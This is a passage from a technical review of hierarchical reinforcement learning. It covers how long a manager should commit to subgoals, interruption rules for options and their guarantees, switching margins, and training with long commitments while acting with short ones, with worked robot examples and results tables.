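Two other papers found similar plateaus. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports good maze performance for gaps of 6 to 14 steps between subgoals, with a slight drop at the larger ones. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports poor results for very small gaps and a broad plateau around 20 to 25 steps. Beyond that, performance may fall because the worker has trouble reaching distant subgoals and the training data contain fewer examples of such long moves. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends a larger gap for navigation than for manipulation.

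Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, varied both the gap and the number of subgoals in a plan. In their task, a simulated pusher must slide a T-shaped block to a random target. They kept the total length of the plan at about 125 steps and divided it in different ways:

| Gap between subgoals | Subgoals in the plan | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 25 | 0.06 |
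| 10 steps | 12 | 0.48 |
| 15 steps | 8 | 0.76 |
| 20 steps | 6 | 0.86 |
| 25 steps | 5 | 0.96 |

With short gaps, the manager has to search for a long chain of subgoals, each of which contributes little. The sweep ends at 25 steps, so it does not show where a gap becomes too long. A plan can have too many subgoals, though. With the gap fixed at 25 steps, success peaked at 0.98 with 6 subgoals and fell to 0.38 with 25. The system replans only after working through every subgoal, so the longest plans are harder to search for and also commit the system for over 600 steps.

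The spacing between subgoals can differ from how long the manager commits to each one. In *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Choi, Lee and Seo (2026) train on subgoals spaced k steps apart, but their system generates a new chain of subgoals with every action, so k determines how far ahead the system aims, and each commitment lasts one step. Anyone reusing a number from such a paper needs to know whether it is the spacing or the commitment period.

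### The subgoal-persistence study

*When to Re-Plan* (Chadha, 2026) is the most direct study of the period. It uses the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a reasoning network that solves puzzles through repeated internal updates, with a slow module and a fast one. Chadha made the slow module a manager that emits a direction every P updates of the fast module. The direction nudges the fast module's updates, and an extra training term, the *alignment loss*, penalises the network when the fast module's net movement over the period points in a different direction. The puzzles come from ARC and ConceptARC, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids.

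The table gives the training loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the symbols of the correct answer. Lower is better.

| Setting | Loss in the sweep | Mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| No subgoals | 1.640 | not repeated |
| P = 1 | 1.674 | not repeated |
| P = 2 | 1.638 | not repeated |
| P = 3 | 1.544 | 1.595 (standard deviation 0.045) |
| P = 4 to 8 | at most 1.590 | 1.601 at P = 4 (standard deviation 0.048) |

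Chadha concludes that persistence, or how long a goal is kept, is the central setting, that replacing goals at every step is worse than having none, and that keeping a goal too long does less harm than replacing it too soon.

The evidence for P = 3 is much weaker after five repeats. It beat the baseline by 0.096 in the sweep, but by only 0.045 on average in the repeats, which is one standard deviation. The sweep's 1.544 is close to the best repeat (1.540), and the worst repeat (1.662) is worse than the baseline. If the baseline varies as much from run to run, the standard error of the average gap is about 0.05, so chance could easily produce the gap. The differences among periods from 3 to 8 are also about one standard deviation, which is too small to rank them.

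The training objective also confounds the comparison between periods. The alignment loss sums one term per period, so halving P doubles its total weight. The weight at P = 2 is the same as at P = 4 with the alignment setting doubled from 0.05 to 0.10. Chadha also ran that second configuration, and its loss was 1.636, almost identical to the 1.638 at P = 2. The weight at P = 1 matches P = 4 with a setting of 0.20, which was also worse than the baseline. The poor results for short periods may therefore come from too much weight on alignment and have little to do with how long goals last. Averaging the terms instead of summing them would separate the two effects.

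Another experiment fits this reading. With P fixed at 4 and the alignment setting at 0.10, on a smaller dataset, the loss was 1.327 with learned directions, 1.230 with random ones and 1.227 with no subgoals. So too much weight on learned directions raises the loss even when the period stays the same, though each figure comes from one run.

All of these numbers are losses on the training data, which may not reflect how many new puzzles the network can solve. On ConceptARC-mini, a separate set of puzzles, the loss was only 0.3% lower with subgoals at P = 3 than without them (2.308 versus 2.316). The puzzles also don't change while the network processes them, so the study can't measure the main drawback of commitment for a robot. The results are weak evidence that very short periods can make subgoals useless, but they provide no evidence that P = 3 is a good choice for other tasks.

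### The case for and against a single number

A fixed period makes it easier to learn which decisions were good. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides this problem for managers and workers into finding which step caused a reward and finding whether a failure was due to a poor goal or poor execution. A fixed period simplifies the first part but does not solve the second. The first is simpler because each of the manager's records covers the same number of steps, so the total rewards after different goals can be compared directly, with the same discount applied to each.

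The review times are also predictable. If the delivery robot's manager chooses a goal every 100 steps, a new goal arrives every ten seconds. A slow manager can start computing the next goal two seconds early, and a person or monitor that must approve each goal can check on schedule.

The third advantage of a fixed period is that it can't collapse to a single step. When a system learns when to end a subtask, as a later section describes, it often drifts to one of two extremes. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe these as a single option that does the whole task and a manager that switches at every step. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the second extreme in language-model agents, where the subgoal shrinks to a temporary note as the agent learns to switch on every turn. A fixed period doesn't prevent the first extreme,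 since the manager can still give the same goal every time.

A drawback of a fixed period is that the worker may reach its goal early and have nothing to do. This doesn't happen when the goal is a direction, as in FeUdal Networks, because a direction has no endpoint. Hierarchical Actor-Critic avoids the problem by letting the manager choose a new goal when the worker reaches the current one. In HIRO, the worker waits for the period to end, although the manager can learn to prevent this by setting goals slightly out of reach.

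A goal can also become outdated partway through a fixed period, and the manager can't replace it until the period ends. The textbook suggests triggering the manager when certain events occur, such as a low battery or a shrinking safety margin, which in effect lets it interrupt the current goal.

No single value of P suits both the easy and hard stretches of a task. Suppose the delivery robot spends half its time in empty corridors, where the best period is 100 steps, and half at busy doorways, where it is 10. The square-root formula from the previous section gives a best single period of 14 steps, and the resulting loss is 29% higher than with the right period in each place. That may be acceptable for the sake of simplicity, but probably not if the hard stretches involve permanent harm.

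### Running a sweep

The published sweeps suggest that a rough search is enough, because performance is similar across a wide range of periods. They also suggest that it is easy to change several things at once by accident. A reasonable procedure follows.

1. **Measure the worker's reach.** Give the worker goals that should take 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, and record how often it arrives. Periods far beyond the point where it starts to miss are unlikely to work.
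2. **Choose widely spaced candidates.** Doubling each time is fine enough. Include P = 1 and a system with no manager, since a hierarchy that can't beat these isn't worth having.
3. **Rescale whatever depends on P.** HIRO applies a discount of 0.99 once per decision by the manager, so the manager looks about 1,000 steps ahead at P = 10 and 10,000 at P = 100. To keep its foresight constant, set the discount to 0.999ᴾ, which is 0.990 at P = 10 and 0.905 at P = 100. Extra losses and penalties, such as the alignment loss or the −H for a missed subgoal, need the same attention.
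4. **Allow for the manager's smaller sample.** Five million steps contain 500,000 decisions at P = 10 but only 50,000 at P = 100. Train until the curves level off, or longer periods will look worse than they are.
5. **Repeat every setting, including the baseline.** With the spread that Chadha found, it takes about eight runs of each setting before a gap of 0.045 is twice its standard error. Score the runs on tasks that the system has not trained on.
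6. **Change the world during the test.** Lock a door or move the target halfway through a period, and record how long the system takes to respond. In a static test, a long period seems to cost nothing.

Srivastava and Jerath followed the usual practice of keeping every other setting the same across their sweep, so the third and fourth points may explain part of the instability at 50 and 100 steps. The best period for training may also differ from the best one for acting, which a later section covers.

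If several periods score about equally well, the shortest is usually the best choice because it gives the quickest response. The exception is a manager that takes a lot of compute to run.

Logs from the sweep can also indicate in which direction to move:

| Measurement | Period too short | Period too long |
|---|---|---|
| Score | No better than without a manager | Falls, and varies more between runs |
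| Progress towards each goal | Hardly more than random jitter | Stops well before the period ends |
| The manager's choices | Successive goals often reverse direction | Asked halfway through, the manager would often pick a different goal |
| Where the worker ends up for a given goal | Close to where it started | Widely scattered |

Missed goals are harder to interpret, because the period may be too short for the distance, the goals may be too ambitious, or the worker may lack skill. Doubling the time allowed while keeping the goals the same separates the first cause from the other two. If the worker now reaches the goals, the period was too short for them, and the designer can either lengthen it or set closer goals. If the worker still misses, more time won't help, and it needs more training or different goals.

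## Interrupting a subtask before it finishes

A manager that commits to a goal for a long time can still drop it early when a new choice would be better. Most work on this idea builds on a rule from Sutton and colleagues and their theorem about it.

### The rule and its guarantee

While option o is running, the manager compares Q(s, o), the value of finishing o, with V(s), the value of choosing afresh in the current state s. It drops o if

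Q(s, o) < V(s)

Both values assume the manager finishes every subtask it starts, so a system that has planned with uninterrupted options has already computed them. Comparing them takes far less computation than finding them did, which is why Sutton and colleagues regard the improvement as requiring almost no extra computation.

The theorem assumes that the options' policies stay fixed, that the manager follows a fixed Markov policy (its choice depends only on the current state), and that Q and V are the true values for that manager. Under these conditions, interruption never lowers the value of any state, and it raises the value of every state from which an interruption might follow.

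The proof can be explained with two robots that start the same option in the same state. Robot A always finishes its options. Robot B applies the rule during this first option and behaves like A afterwards. Until the rule fires, both choose actions with the same probabilities. If it fires in state x, B's expected return from there is V(x), while A's is Q(x, o), which is lower. If the option might have ended in x anyway, A's expected return is a weighted average of the two, which is still no higher than V(x). Averaged over all possible trajectories, B does at least as well as A.

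The same argument extends to every option. B's value is the reward from the first option plus the discounted value of behaving like A from then on. Applying the rule during the second option as well can only raise that later value, and likewise for the third. After n options, the value of A's remaining behaviour is multiplied by a discount factor of at most γⁿ. This factor approaches zero as n grows, so the total value approaches that of a robot that always applies the rule.

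Suppose the delivery robot is 100 steps from the east doorway, and a side corridor at the halfway point leads to another doorway 100 steps away. Reaching either doorway is worth 1, and γ is 0.99. One time in five, someone locks the east door just as the robot gets halfway. A robot that finishes its option drives to the locked door, comes back, and then takes the side corridor. That takes 200 more steps, so continuing is worth 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.13. Turning into the side corridor at once is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. At the start of the trip, the interruption rule raises the robot's expected value from 0.31 to 0.34.

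Under the theorem, a manager can skip any interruption that the rule allows, so it can check rarely or require a larger gap and still do no worse than a manager that always finishes. However, interrupting more often is not always better. Suppose that finishing the current option is worth 5, a fresh choice at the next junction is worth 6, and a fresh choice at the one after is worth 10. A manager that checks at both junctions turns off at the first and gets 6, while one that checks only at the second gets 10. Q leaves out the better choice because it is calculated as if the robot will drive past the second junction. Recalculating the values with interruption allowed would fix this. The next section covers training for interrupted execution and how the guarantee can fail in deeper hierarchies.

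If the manager always picks the best option, the rule drops o whenever another option scores higher. Checking at every step is then equivalent to choosing again at every step, as Liu and Jing (2026) prove in *When Do Options Help?*. An option lasts longer than one step only because it keeps scoring best. Sutton and colleagues point out that options are still useful in this limiting case because they speed up planning. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes a version of this scheme for hierarchies with several levels.

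### Cutting corners

Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* (1993) may be the first demonstration that interruption helps, according to Sutton and colleagues. Her agent moves on a grid where a move ends in the intended cell only one time in five, and otherwise in a neighbouring one. It heads for the next landmark on its route but picks a new one as soon as it enters a different region, so it rarely passes through a landmark. In runs of 20,000 steps, it reached goals at a higher rate than a learner without landmarks early on, but at a slightly lower rate by the end. Kaelbling did not test an agent that always reaches each landmark before switching, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of switching early.

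The first example from Sutton and colleagues isolates the effect of interruption. An agent crosses an open plane to reach a goal landmark, moving 0.01 in any direction at each step. It loses 1 point per step, so the best policy is the fastest. The agent has seven options, each of which heads straight for one landmark and can start only within a certain distance of it.

| How the agent moves | Steps to the goal |
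|---|---|
| Runs each option to its landmark | 600 |
| Interrupts options by the rule | 474 |
| Best path using single moves | 425 |

Interruption closes 72% of the gap between the committed agent and the best possible path. The landmarks are only a means of reaching the goal, and visiting each one exactly makes the path longer. The interrupting agent shortens its path by turning towards a later landmark before it reaches the current one. Nothing unexpected happens along the way, so none of this gain comes from reacting to change. The agent still has to head straight for some landmark at every moment, which is probably why it does not match the best path.

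In the second example, the agent must push a mass along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to rest at 1, and the other brings it to rest at 2 but can start only beyond 0.5. Each option ends only when position and velocity are within 0.0001 of their targets. Reaching the goal takes over 200 steps if both options run to completion, and 121 with interruption.

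The equations of motion explain the size of the saving. The first option covers 99% of its distance in about 50 steps, then needs roughly another 50 to satisfy its ending rule. The mass passes 0.5 after about 15 steps, and an agent that switches there avoids the slow final approach to position 1 and doesn't have to accelerate again. A strict ending rule can therefore waste time when the next option doesn't need the precision. Both examples favour interruption, though, because the values are exact and switching carries no penalty.

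### How often to check

With a check interval of k, the manager applies the rule only every k steps, which the theorem allows.

Klissarov and colleagues point out that k changes what the state must include. When k is 1, the current state and the running option are enough to predict what comes next, but when k is larger, the number of steps until the next check also matters. Suppose the delivery robot is at the side corridor, its option is "east doorway" and someone has just locked that door. If a check is due now, the robot turns into the corridor and its position is worth 0.37. If the next check is nine steps away, the robot drives nine steps too far and nine steps back, so the same position is worth 0.31. As with the time left in a fixed goal period, the remedy is to add the number of steps left until the next check to the state, which for a neural network means one more input.

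The earlier formula for the best period also gives a rough value for k if we replace the time for a full decision with the time for one check. For the delivery robot, a decision took 5 steps and the best period was about 71. If a check only compares two values and takes 5 milliseconds, or 0.05 steps, the best interval is √(2 × 0.05/0.002), or about 7 steps. This works only if a check is much faster than a decision. If the manager has to run in full to produce V(s), a check takes as long as a decision.

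Unlike a check interval, a cap ends the option after k steps regardless of the values. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) analyses a cap for language-model agents that work on machine-learning experiments in sessions. After k experiments, the system ends the session and clears the agent's context. The 1999 theorem guarantees no loss only if the fresh session is worth at least as much as continuing. A cap does not test this, so it can interrupt sessions that were going well, and it helps overall only if the gains from other interruptions outweigh those losses.

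### Tasks without an end

A delivery robot that works all year has no final delivery, and its owner may care more about deliveries per hour than about a discounted total. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, extended the theorem to this case. Values in their version measure how far the future reward exceeds the long-run average:

q(s, o) = E[(r₁ − r̄) + (r₂ − r̄) + …]

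Here r̄ is the manager's average reward per step, so an option that takes 50 steps has to earn more than 50 r̄ to count as better than average. The rule for interrupting is the same, and Wan and colleagues proved that it never lowers the average reward. The proof begins like the discounted one, then adds up the comparison over many options and divides by the total time, so any advantage from the starting state disappears. According to the theorem, the average also strictly rises if an interruption is possible from some state. This presumably requires interruptions to keep recurring, since a single one has no effect on a long-run average.

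A test of the rule used a version of the four-room grid in which the agent travels to a goal over and over. The agent had only the hallway options, and the goal was away from any hallway. The options move at random outside the cells they are designed for. Without interruption, the best strategy is to go to the lower hallway and then rely on those random moves to reach the goal. With interruption, the agent can approach from the left hallway, start the option for the lower one, and drop that option when the agent is next to the goal. Over 30 runs of 400,000 steps, the interrupting agent reached a higher reward rate.

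That result is for a medium step size, the setting that controls how far each new experience moves the value estimates. With a large or small step size, the interrupting agent learned more slowly than the one that finished its options. This is probably because an interrupting agent acts on its value estimates at every step, and those estimates are unstable when the step size is too large and out of date when it is too small. The theorem applies only once the values are correct, so it does not rule out slower learning.

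### Checking whether a goal is still valid

Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2022), in *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning*, applied interruption to goals rather than to a fixed set of options. They built on HiTS, in which the manager sets both a target and the time in which the worker should reach it. In their version, the manager proposes a new goal at every step and compares it with the current one. It reuses the random numbers from its original choice, so any difference between the two goals reflects a change in the situation rather than new random sampling.

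They tried two tests for dropping a goal:

- **By value.** The manager drops the goal if the proposal's Q exceeds the current goal's by more than half the standard deviation of recent Q values.
- **By direction.** Each goal implies a velocity, the distance to the target divided by the time left. The manager drops the goal if the two velocities differ by more than their average speed. For equal speeds, this means a change of direction of more than 60 degrees.

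The method also requires a change in discounting, so Bortkiewicz and colleagues discount by elapsed steps. Many hierarchical systems instead discount once per decision by the manager, which lets a manager that controls how long its decisions last make a coming penalty look smaller by making more decisions before it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away keeps 99% of its weight after one long decision, but 37% after 100 short ones.

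The method had a higher success rate than HiTS on four of seven simulated tasks and the same rate on UR5Reacher, a robot-arm task. The paper's tally leaves out the other two, Pendulum and Platforms. The clearest improvements came on the two tasks with random events. In one, a ship must pass a drawbridge that starts to open after 400, 500 or 600 steps. In the other, a moving platform that the agent needs may freeze at any moment. The new discounting alone made no consistent difference, so the improvement probably comes from interruption.

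Bortkiewicz and colleagues also recorded when the interruptions happened. On the drawbridge task, many came within 100 steps after the bridge began to move. The bridge takes 63 steps to open far enough, so a short delay is reasonable. After a platform froze, the interruptions were more spread out, probably because a freeze does not immediately make the current goal a bad one.

Two of the four successes, Drawbridge and Ant4Rooms, were on tasks without random events. Interruption can help there because the worker sometimes fails to do what the manager expected. However, the study does not include HiTS with shorter goals, so simply having the manager decide more often might give some of the same benefit. The study also uses the same thresholds throughout, so it does not show how much the results depend on them.

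### What the theorem leaves out

In a real system, Q and V are estimates, and the manager's policy keeps changing while the agent learns. Liu and Jing point out that two of the theorem's conditions therefore fail during learning. Errors can then compound, as a later section describes.

Even after training, estimation errors tend to make the rule interrupt too often. A manager that picks the best option computes V as the largest of several estimates, and the largest is often an overestimate. Suppose five alternatives are worth exactly as much as the current option, and every estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the best alternative will look 0.58 better than the current option, even though switching gains nothing.

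Switching also has drawbacks that the values may omit. If the state includes the robot's speed, V correctly reflects the time lost in braking and turning, but it reflects gearbox wear only if the designer has put wear into the reward. Otherwise, a robot that follows the rule perfectly can reverse twice a second, earning slightly more reward but wearing out its gearbox within weeks.

Workers that need time to settle cause a related problem. If the delivery robot takes ten steps to turn around, and the manager has no information about its speed or heading, V will be too high for any option that requires a turn. A manager that checks every five steps could switch options twice during one turn, and the robot might never make progress. The better remedy is to include the worker's motion in the state. A simpler remedy is a minimum dwell time, in which the manager does not check for, say, 20 steps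 after each switch. This is compatible with the theorem, but a bad choice will then last at least two seconds.

### A switching margin

Suppose continuing is worth 7.0, the best alternative is worth 7.4, and switching carries a penalty of 0.2. If these values are exact, switching gains 7.4 − 0.2 − 7.0 = 0.2, so the manager should switch. In general, with a switching penalty of c, the manager should interrupt if V(s) − c is greater than Q(s, o). The proof still works because switching is worth more than continuing even after subtracting c.

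Now suppose that each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction. Continuing is really worth between 6.5 and 7.5, and switching, after its cost, between 6.7 and 7.7. The switch could gain as much as 1.2 or lose as much as 0.8. If each value can be off by ε, the gap between them can be off by 2ε, so a switch is certain to help only if the estimated gap exceeds the margin

m = c + 2ε

| What the manager allows for | Margin | Decision when the gap is 0.4 |
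|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Switch |
| Switching cost of 0.2 | 0.2 | Switch |
| The cost, and an error of 0.5 in the gap | 0.7 | Continue |
| The cost, and an error of 0.5 in each value | 1.2 | Continue |

The third row applies if the 0.5 refers to the gap itself. Errors in Q and V often have a common cause, such as a network that overrates every position near the east end of the building. These shared errors cancel in the gap, so it is better to measure the gap's error directly. One way is to simulate both continuing and switching from each recorded situation, then compare the difference in outcome with the difference the manager predicted.

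For a single decision, a margin based on the worst case is too cautious. If the errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.5 each, and there is no other reason to expect a particular gap, the switch in the example has a 61% chance of helping and gains 0.2 on average. A larger margin makes sense because the manager checks many times. Suppose both choices are really worth 7.0 and the errors are new at each check. Without an allowance for error, the manager switches at 39% of checks, so on a trip with ten checks it makes about four pointless switches and loses 0.8 in total. With a margin of 1.2, it switches at 4.5% of checks and loses about 0.09.

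More frequent checks require a larger margin. To keep the chance of any pointless switch at 5% per trip, the margin has to be about 1.8 with ten checks and 2.3 with a hundred. These figures are somewhat too high because they treat the checks as independent, whereas a trained network's errors change little from one step to the next.

A margin also prevents rapid switching back and forth. The manager leaves A for B only when B looks better by m, and returns only when A looks better by m. The estimated gap must therefore change by 2m, or 2.4 in the example, before the manager switches back. Errors of up to 0.5 in each value can change the gap by at most 2.0, so they cannot cause a round trip on their own. Thermostats use the same principle to avoid turning a boiler on and off every few seconds.

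The value test of Bortkiewicz and colleagues is also a switching margin, but it scales with the spread of the Q values rather than with their error, which makes it easy to use the same setting on different tasks. However, if some trips are much longer than others, the spread will be large and the manager will be slow to switch, even if its estimates are accurate.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) proposes a penalty that varies with the situation, for use while a system learns when to end its options. The penalty equals the current option's lead over the best alternative, or zero if it has no lead. This protects an option that is clearly ahead, for instance from a manager that sometimes picks a worse one at random. But it gives almost no protection when two options are nearly equal, which is when noise causes the most needless switches, so it would not replace a fixed margin at run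 time.

Any margin makes the manager miss some improvements. With exact values, a manager with a margin of 1.2 would stay with an option that is worse by up to 1.2, and so miss a gain of up to 1.0 after the switching cost. With errors of up to 0.5 in each value, the missed gain could reach 2.0, because the estimated gap between the options might be 1.0 too small.

A margin also delays the response to problems that develop gradually. If a corridor is slowly filling with people and the gap grows by 0.05 per step, a manager with a margin of 0.2 reacts after 4 steps, and one with a margin of 1.2 after 24. At ten steps a second, the larger margin means two more seconds of driving into a crowd. A designer can reduce the delay by improving the value estimates, which allows a smaller margin, or by exempting specific events, such as a blocked path, from the margin. An outside stop should bypass the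 margin.

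## Training with long commitments and acting with short ones

A two-level system can follow one commitment schedule while it collects experience, assume a second in the values it learns, and use a third when deployed. Most designs use call-and-return execution for all three. Liu and Jing, in their paper on semi-Markov suboptimality, argue that the three should be chosen separately. For example, the delivery robot could drive all the way to each doorway during training, learn what each doorway is worth to a manager that can switch subgoals at any step, and then switch freely on its rounds.

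### Why long commitments help exploration

A robot that picks a new random direction at every step mostly undoes its progress. After N steps, its typical distance from the start is √N step lengths. If it holds each direction for c steps, it makes N/c independent moves of length c, and the distance becomes c × √(N/c), or √(cN). At 0.1 metres per step, 1,000 random steps take the delivery robot about 3 metres. If it holds each direction for 100 steps, the same 1,000 steps take it about 32 metres, which is probably far enough to find another room.

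In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum and five co-authors separately tested the effects of two settings that HIRO normally ties together. One is how long the robot pursues each goal while collecting data, and the other is how many steps each of the manager's training records covers. HIRO normally uses 10 steps for both. They varied each setting on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze or pushes blocks, with five runs of 10 million steps per setting.

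Holding goals for longer during data collection tended to help on three tasks and made no difference in the maze. Even with a new goal at every step, the hierarchy often made some progress, while an agent without a hierarchy made almost none. Training records that covered more than one step were crucial on two of the tasks, but lengthening them further had no clear benefit.

They then trained an agent without a hierarchy on 70% its own experience and 30% the hierarchical agent's. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the maze, as long as each update added up the actual rewards from several steps (three worked best) before relying on an estimate. The same kind of agent made almost no progress when it trained only on its own experience, so it had mainly lacked good experience.

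The last experiment removed the manager but still let agents act for several steps at a time. In one version, five agents learned to maximise the task's reward, and a randomly chosen one took control for several steps. In the other, control switched at random between an agent that pursued the reward and one that headed for random locations. Each version matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks, and both almost always did better when an agent kept control for several steps than when control could change at every step.

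This result suggests that long commitments are useful largely because of the data they produce, so the trained system may not need to keep them. All four tasks use the same robot, with only five runs per setting, so the result may not hold for other kinds of hierarchy.

### Two ways to lose by committing

Liu and Jing split the loss from commitment into two parts. Their analysis relies on the earlier distinction between a subtask's ending rule, β, which determines its score, and its decision-interruption rule, β̂, which determines when the manager chooses again.

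When a subtask ends, the worker receives a final reward. This can be the manager's value for the state where the subtask ends if the worker is an option, or zero if the worker pursues goals. Call-and-return execution sets β̂ equal to β. Setting β̂ to 1 instead lets the manager choose again at every step without changing the scoring.

Their value equations divide each time step into four stages:

1. The manager chooses a subtask if it is due to choose, and the worker chooses an action.
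2. The robot moves, and each task collects its reward.
3. The ending rule closes any finished task and adds its final reward.
4. The interruption rule determines who chooses next.

A change of schedule affects only the fourth stage, so a designer can calculate what the same subtasks are worth under any schedule.

A small grid example shows both losses. An agent moves along a rectangular corridor around a solid block, starting near the bottom right corner, at (4, 0), and has to reach the top left corner, (0, 8). Each move adds a penalty of 1. The left route takes 12 moves and the right route takes 14. The manager always sets a subgoal exactly five moves away, so it has two choices, one in each direction. When the agent arrives at a bottom corner, there is a 50% chance that it is carried further along its route, either two cells up to (0, 2) from the left corner or all the way to the top right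 corner, (5, 8), from the right one.

| Manager's policy | Finishes every subgoal | Chooses afresh at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Best for finishing subgoals | −12 | −11 |
| Best for fresh choices | −14 | −8 |

**−12.** The manager goes left, and its first subgoal is (0, 1), just above the corner. If the random event carries the agent to (0, 2), the agent has overshot the subgoal and must go back down before continuing. The trip takes 12 moves with or without the event.

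With fresh choices, the same policy picks a new subgoal at (0, 2) and keeps going up. It needs 10 moves if the event happens and 12 if it doesn't, so it averages 11 moves, for a return of −11.

A manager trained for fresh choices goes right instead, for an average return of −8. It reaches the corner in one move. If nothing happens there, it steps up one cell and back down to try again, which takes two moves. It needs one such retry on average, and the top corridor takes another five moves, so the total is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 moves.

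If this last policy has to finish its subgoals, its return is −14. Its first subgoal is (5, 4), halfway up the right side, so when the event carries the agent to the top, the agent has to walk four cells back down. It therefore takes 14 moves every time.

Execution accounts for the loss from −11 to −12, which a designer can recover by changing the schedule at deployment. Training accounts for the loss from −8 to −11. Interrupting the old policy can't recover this second loss, because that policy never steps into the right corner, where the random event could carry the agent to the top. If a designer instead trains a manager for fresh choices and later slows it down to save computation, the manager may do worse than one trained for the slow schedule, as the −14 shows.

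Liu and Jing prove that the four returns in a two-level system always come in this order, with ties possible, if the environment is Markov, the worker's policies stay fixed and the manager's policy is optimal for the schedule it was trained on. The order does not show how large the two losses are in practice.

### Learning about a schedule without following it

To avoid the training loss, a manager has to learn the values of fresh choices, preferably from data it collected with long commitments. *Intra-Option Learning about Temporally Abstract Actions* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1998) describes one way to do this.

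The standard method waits until an option ends and then updates the value of that option alone. *Intra-option learning* makes an update after every step, for every option that would have chosen the same action. If the delivery robot moves one step east, it can learn about "east doorway" and also about "charging station", if the charger lies in the same direction. Each update moves Q(s, o) towards

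r + γ[(1 − β(s′))·Q(s′, o) + β(s′)·max Q(s′, o′)]

The bracketed term is the value of arriving in s′ while option o is running. The option either continues or ends, and if it ends, the manager picks the best option available.

Sutton and colleagues tested this in the four-room grid with an agent that only made random single moves. It learned accurate values for all eight hallway options without running any of them. In a second test, where the agent could also run the hallway options, intra-option learning reached accurate values faster than two methods that wait for options to end. Sutton and colleagues also proved that intra-option learning converges to the correct values for options with deterministic policies, whichever options the agent runs, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

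The β in this formula can differ from the rule that ended the option in the data. Suppose there is no reward on this step, γ is 0.99, continuing is worth 0.40 and the best fresh choice is worth 0.60. The update moves towards 0.40 if β is 0 and towards 0.59 if β is 1. The second target is right for a manager that chooses afresh at every step, even if the robot in the data drove all the way to its doorway. Similarly, Q-learning, the best-known method for single actions, explores with random moves but learns the value of acting without them.

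An agent can end its options by one rule, ζ, while learning values for another, β. One-step updates learn these values slowly, because information about a reward moves back only one step at a time. Updates that cover a longer sequence are faster, but they include rewards that the agent received only because it stayed with an option that β might have ended earlier. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method, Q(β), that corrects for this.

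At each step, the method calculates the gap between the old estimate and what the next step suggests, and uses the gap to correct the estimates for earlier states as well. For each step back in time, it multiplies the correction by the discount and by

c = 1 − β(s) + β(s)·μ(s, o)

The factor c is the probability that the agent would still be following o under the target rule. Either the option doesn't end in s, or it ends, with probability β, and the manager picks it again, with probability μ(s, o). If β is 0.5 and μ is 0.2, then c is 0.6, and a gap that appears five steps later is weighted by 0.6⁵, or about 8%, before discounting. If the manager always picks the same option again, c is 1 and the later rewards count in full.

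Harutyunyan and colleagues also proved that, with a fixed set of options and a manager that always picks the best one, a rule that ends options more often never leads to a worse final solution. Their method therefore allows long options for fast learning and short ones for a good result. They tried it on three tasks:

- **A chain of 19 states.** One option runs to the left end and the other to the right end. The method's errors shrank as the options in the data got longer, whereas the errors of an ordinary update grew.
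- **A grid with cliffs along its edges.** Four options each run straight to one edge, so an agent that finishes them reaches the goal quickly but pays a penalty for the cliffs. Only Q(β) learned to do better than the best policy that finishes its options.
- **Pinball.** The agent steers a ball past obstacles through landmarks that lie off the best path. Longer options in the data helped a great deal. However, a simpler agent did about as well as Q(β) by learning with complete options and ending them early only when it was tested.

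The Pinball result suggests that the training loss is sometimes small enough to ignore. Harutyunyan and colleagues suspect that the task's noise and its many policies of similar value hide their method's advantage. They did not prove that the method converges when it learns step by step from live experience.

*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) applies a related idea to sequences of actions. The system learns the value of long sequences, which quickly passes reward information back to earlier steps, but its policy produces only the first part of each sequence. To train that policy, a second value estimate predicts how good each short sequence would be if the best continuation followed. The robot can then respond sooner and still learn faster.

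### Tests of separate schedules

Liu and Jing compared five combinations of schedules in the four-room grid. They used option-critic, a method that learns options and their ending rules together (covered in the next section).

| Design | Collecting data | Learning target | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Complete options | Complete options | Complete options |
| Switched | Complete options | Complete options | Fresh choices |
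| Two-stage | Complete options, then fresh choices | Same as the data | Fresh choices |
| One-stage | Complete options | Fresh choices | Fresh choices |
| Fresh from the start | Fresh choices | Fresh choices | Fresh choices |

The two-stage design stops training the options after 500 episodes, and the manager then learns to use them with fresh choices.

The grid had one of two kinds of random event. In a slip, the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell. In a teleport, it lands on a random free cell anywhere in the grid, and it can also slip when it doesn't teleport. Liu and Jing set the probability of the event to 1/6, 1/3 or 1/2 and gave the agent four or eight options, for twelve settings in total. The next table gives the mean number of steps to the goal at a probability of 1/3, with the standard deviation across ten policies. Liu and Jing tested each policy for 35 episodes at each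 of ten points about halfway through training.

| Setting | Committed | Switched | Two-stage | One-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, 4 options | 48.8 ± 38.8 | 41.8 ± 35.1 | 34.0 ± 27.2 | 16.5 ± 1.8 |
| Slips, 8 options | 28.9 ± 4.4 | 23.4 ± 3.2 | 18.0 ± 2.2 | 16.8 ± 2.1 |
| Teleports, 4 options | 138.4 ± 34.6 | 110.2 ± 29.9 | 104.9 ± 73.4 | 72.7 ± 17.3 |
| Teleports, 8 options | 131.3 ± 27.7 | 104.8 ± 18.5 | 69.6 ± 10.6 | 69.1 ± 11.6 |

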